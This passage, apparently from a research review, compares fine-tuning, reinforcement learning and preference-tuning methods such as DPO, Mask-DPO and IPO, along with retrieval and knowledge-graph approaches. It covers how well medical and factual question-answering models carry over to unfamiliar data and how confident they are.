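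According to the published figures, the fine-tuned model correctly answered fewer than one in five of the questions whose correct answer was "no". It had evidently learned to say "yes" far too often for this dataset. GSPO largely avoided this problem, although its balanced accuracy also fell, by 2.8 points.

This seems to conflict with the NIH result, where supervised fine-tuning transferred better than GRPO. One difference is that Berger and colleagues fine-tuned on written reasoning, while Dong and colleagues had only short answers. A model can reproduce short answers by learning which ones are common. Reproducing a description of the image may teach it something more general, but neither study tests this explanation.

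The GRASP method combines the two kinds of training. For each question, the model writes eight answers with reasoning, and reinforcement learning rewards the better ones. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the correct answer after the model's own reasoning, with weight

λ = 0.4 × (1 − p)

where p is the share of the eight answers that were correct. A question the model always gets wrong has a weight of 0.4, and one it always gets right has a weight of zero. This raised accuracy on SLAKE to 78.2 per cent and reached 28.6 per cent on the new dataset, slightly more than GSPO alone. Another combination, which switches between the two kinds of training for each question, did a little better on the new dataset, at 29.8 per cent. The choice between fitting familiar data and coping with new data is therefore not as stark as the separate methods suggest. Still, none of these models answered even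 a third of the new questions correctly by the strict measure, which gives no credit for synonyms.

### Unfamiliar topics in text

Gu and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence on how far DPO's effect spreads. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text-only model, and 8,046 general-knowledge questions about 2,682 topics. For each question, the model wrote several answers, and a second model marked every sentence as true or false. The answer with the largest share of true sentences became the preferred answer, and the one with the smallest share became the rejected answer.

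Even a good answer may contain a false sentence, and ordinary DPO would reward it. Mask-DPO leaves such sentences out of the loss:

margin = β × (sum of log-ratios of the true sentences in y_w) − β × (sum of log-ratios of the false sentences in y_l)

For a report on the woman's X-ray, this would avoid penalising a correct statement about her heart just because the same report put the opacity in the wrong lung.

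On 177 questions about topics absent from the training data, the share of true sentences rose from 49.2 to 77.5 per cent, compared with 68.4 per cent for plain DPO. However, the model that judged these sentences had also marked the training answers. FactScore, a different measure, rose only from 19.4 to 25.6 per cent on the same questions, so some of the larger gain may reflect what the judge model tends to mark as true.

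Gu and colleagues also had the model write biographies, which changed both the topics and the form of the task. FactScore rose from 30.3 to 39.4 per cent. Incorrect facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2, so the tuned model was more reliable partly because its biographies contained fewer claims. FactTune, an earlier method that also uses DPO, reached 38.0 per cent with 15.9 correct facts per biography, which may be the better trade-off.

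Variety in the training data mattered more than quantity. With 2,682 training questions, the model scored 69.0 per cent when each question had its own topic and 65.0 per cent when the questions covered only 894 topics. If the same holds for medical images, developers would gain more from training pairs that cover many hospitals and diseases than from extra questions about the same X-rays.

The benefit was also greater for topics close to the training topics. Gu and colleagues used the model's internal vectors to split the training topics into a half near the test topics and a half far from them. Training on the near half gave 73.4 per cent, and training on the far half gave 68.9. They suggest that a model stores topics in something like a graph, and that correcting one topic also corrects its neighbours. If so, preference pairs about pneumonia might improve answers about a collapsed lung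 but do little for retinal disease.

The source of the answers made an even larger difference. The score was 77.5 per cent with pairs from the model's own answers but 59.4 per cent with pairs from another model. When the preferred answers came from the same model with a reference document in its prompt, the score was 39.4 per cent, lower than before tuning. Medical methods that use reference answers or GPT-4o's corrections as the preferred answers may have the same problem, although the experiment involved neither images nor medicine.

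### Whether a graph helps when the data change

A triple such as (levofloxacin, avoid in, myasthenia gravis) remains true at a new hospital, so retrieved facts should hold up better than patterns learned from one dataset, provided the system can still identify what to search for.

HeteroRAG's results only partly support this argument. Removing the graph lowered accuracy by 1.8, 2.8 and 6.4 points on the three sets in the final version of the paper, but by only 0.5, 2.6 and 0.3 points in the earlier one. The larger loss on OMVQA-Rad once it became unfamiliar fits the argument. But Quilt-VQA was unfamiliar in both versions, and the graph's apparent benefit there rose from one additional correct answer to 22. Because the effect varies so much between versions, it is weak evidence for claims about pathology.

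The evidence that retrieved documents in general help is better. K-LLaVA, which learns to use them through supervised fine-tuning, lost 1.5 points of accuracy on OMVQA-Oph between the two versions of the paper, while supervised fine-tuning without retrieval lost 5.0. On OMVQA-Rad, K-LLaVA's accuracy hardly changed, while supervised fine-tuning alone lost 3.0 points. Neither method uses reports, so the change in the report search cannot explain the difference. The documents seem to have made up for some of the missing training questions.

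A graph cannot compensate when an unfamiliar scanner causes the model to misread a scan. HalluciGuard-Eye's hallucination rate rose by 2.4 points on photographs from a new source. Its closest competitor, which also uses a graph, had a similar increase. *MKG-RAG-BENCH* showed that a graph can also be unsuitable for the new data.

The case for a graph is strongest when medical facts change, as the tests with invented facts showed. Retraining a tuned model on the new facts may also erase older knowledge. In *ECSA*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this in medical question answering. They store what the model learns from each new task in a small, separate set of trained vectors and freeze the earlier sets. They report a forgetting rate of 13.5 per cent, so the model still lost some older knowledge. They did not test preference tuning.

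### Confidence on unfamiliar images

A drop in accuracy at a new hospital would be less dangerous if the model also became less confident, but the DPO loss gives some reason to expect it to become more confident. In most medical pairs the same answer is always preferred, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it never reaches a minimum. With β at 0.1, reducing the loss to 0.105 requires a margin of 2.2, or a difference of 22 between the two log-ratios. The odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one are then about 3.5 billion times higher than under the reference model. Training may stop long before that point, but every step makes the probabilities more extreme.

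IPO, one of the losses in the CheXalign experiments, sets a limit. If d is the difference between the two log-ratios, its loss is

L_IPO = (d − 1 / (2τ))²

where τ is a positive constant. The loss is lowest when d equals 1 / (2τ) and rises again beyond that. This should reduce overfitting, and IPO did keep its gains at the second hospital, but Hein and colleagues did not measure the confidence of the tuned models.

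None of the other studies of tuned medical models described here measures confidence on unfamiliar data either. *HalluCXR* showed that models without this kind of tuning already report near-perfect confidence in findings they have invented. Most preference pairs offer no way to express doubt, and FIRE-MPO's training even favours a definite false answer when noise hides the evidence. Mask-DPO's shorter biographies show a kind of caution, but a reader can't tell from them which of the remaining statements are doubtful.

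Researchers could usefully give the original and tuned models the same X-rays from a new hospital and compare each model's confidence with its accuracy. For example, a tuned model might be 90 per cent confident at both a familiar hospital and the new one, but correct 85 per cent of the time at the familiar hospital and 60 per cent at the new one. The gap between confidence and accuracy would grow from 5 points to 30, and a doctor could not tell from the model's confidence that it had become less accurate.

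Developers could also include pairs in which "I cannot tell which lobe is affected" is the preferred answer when the image is too poor to settle the question. They would need matching pairs in which a definite answer is preferred for a clear image, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by always declining to answer.
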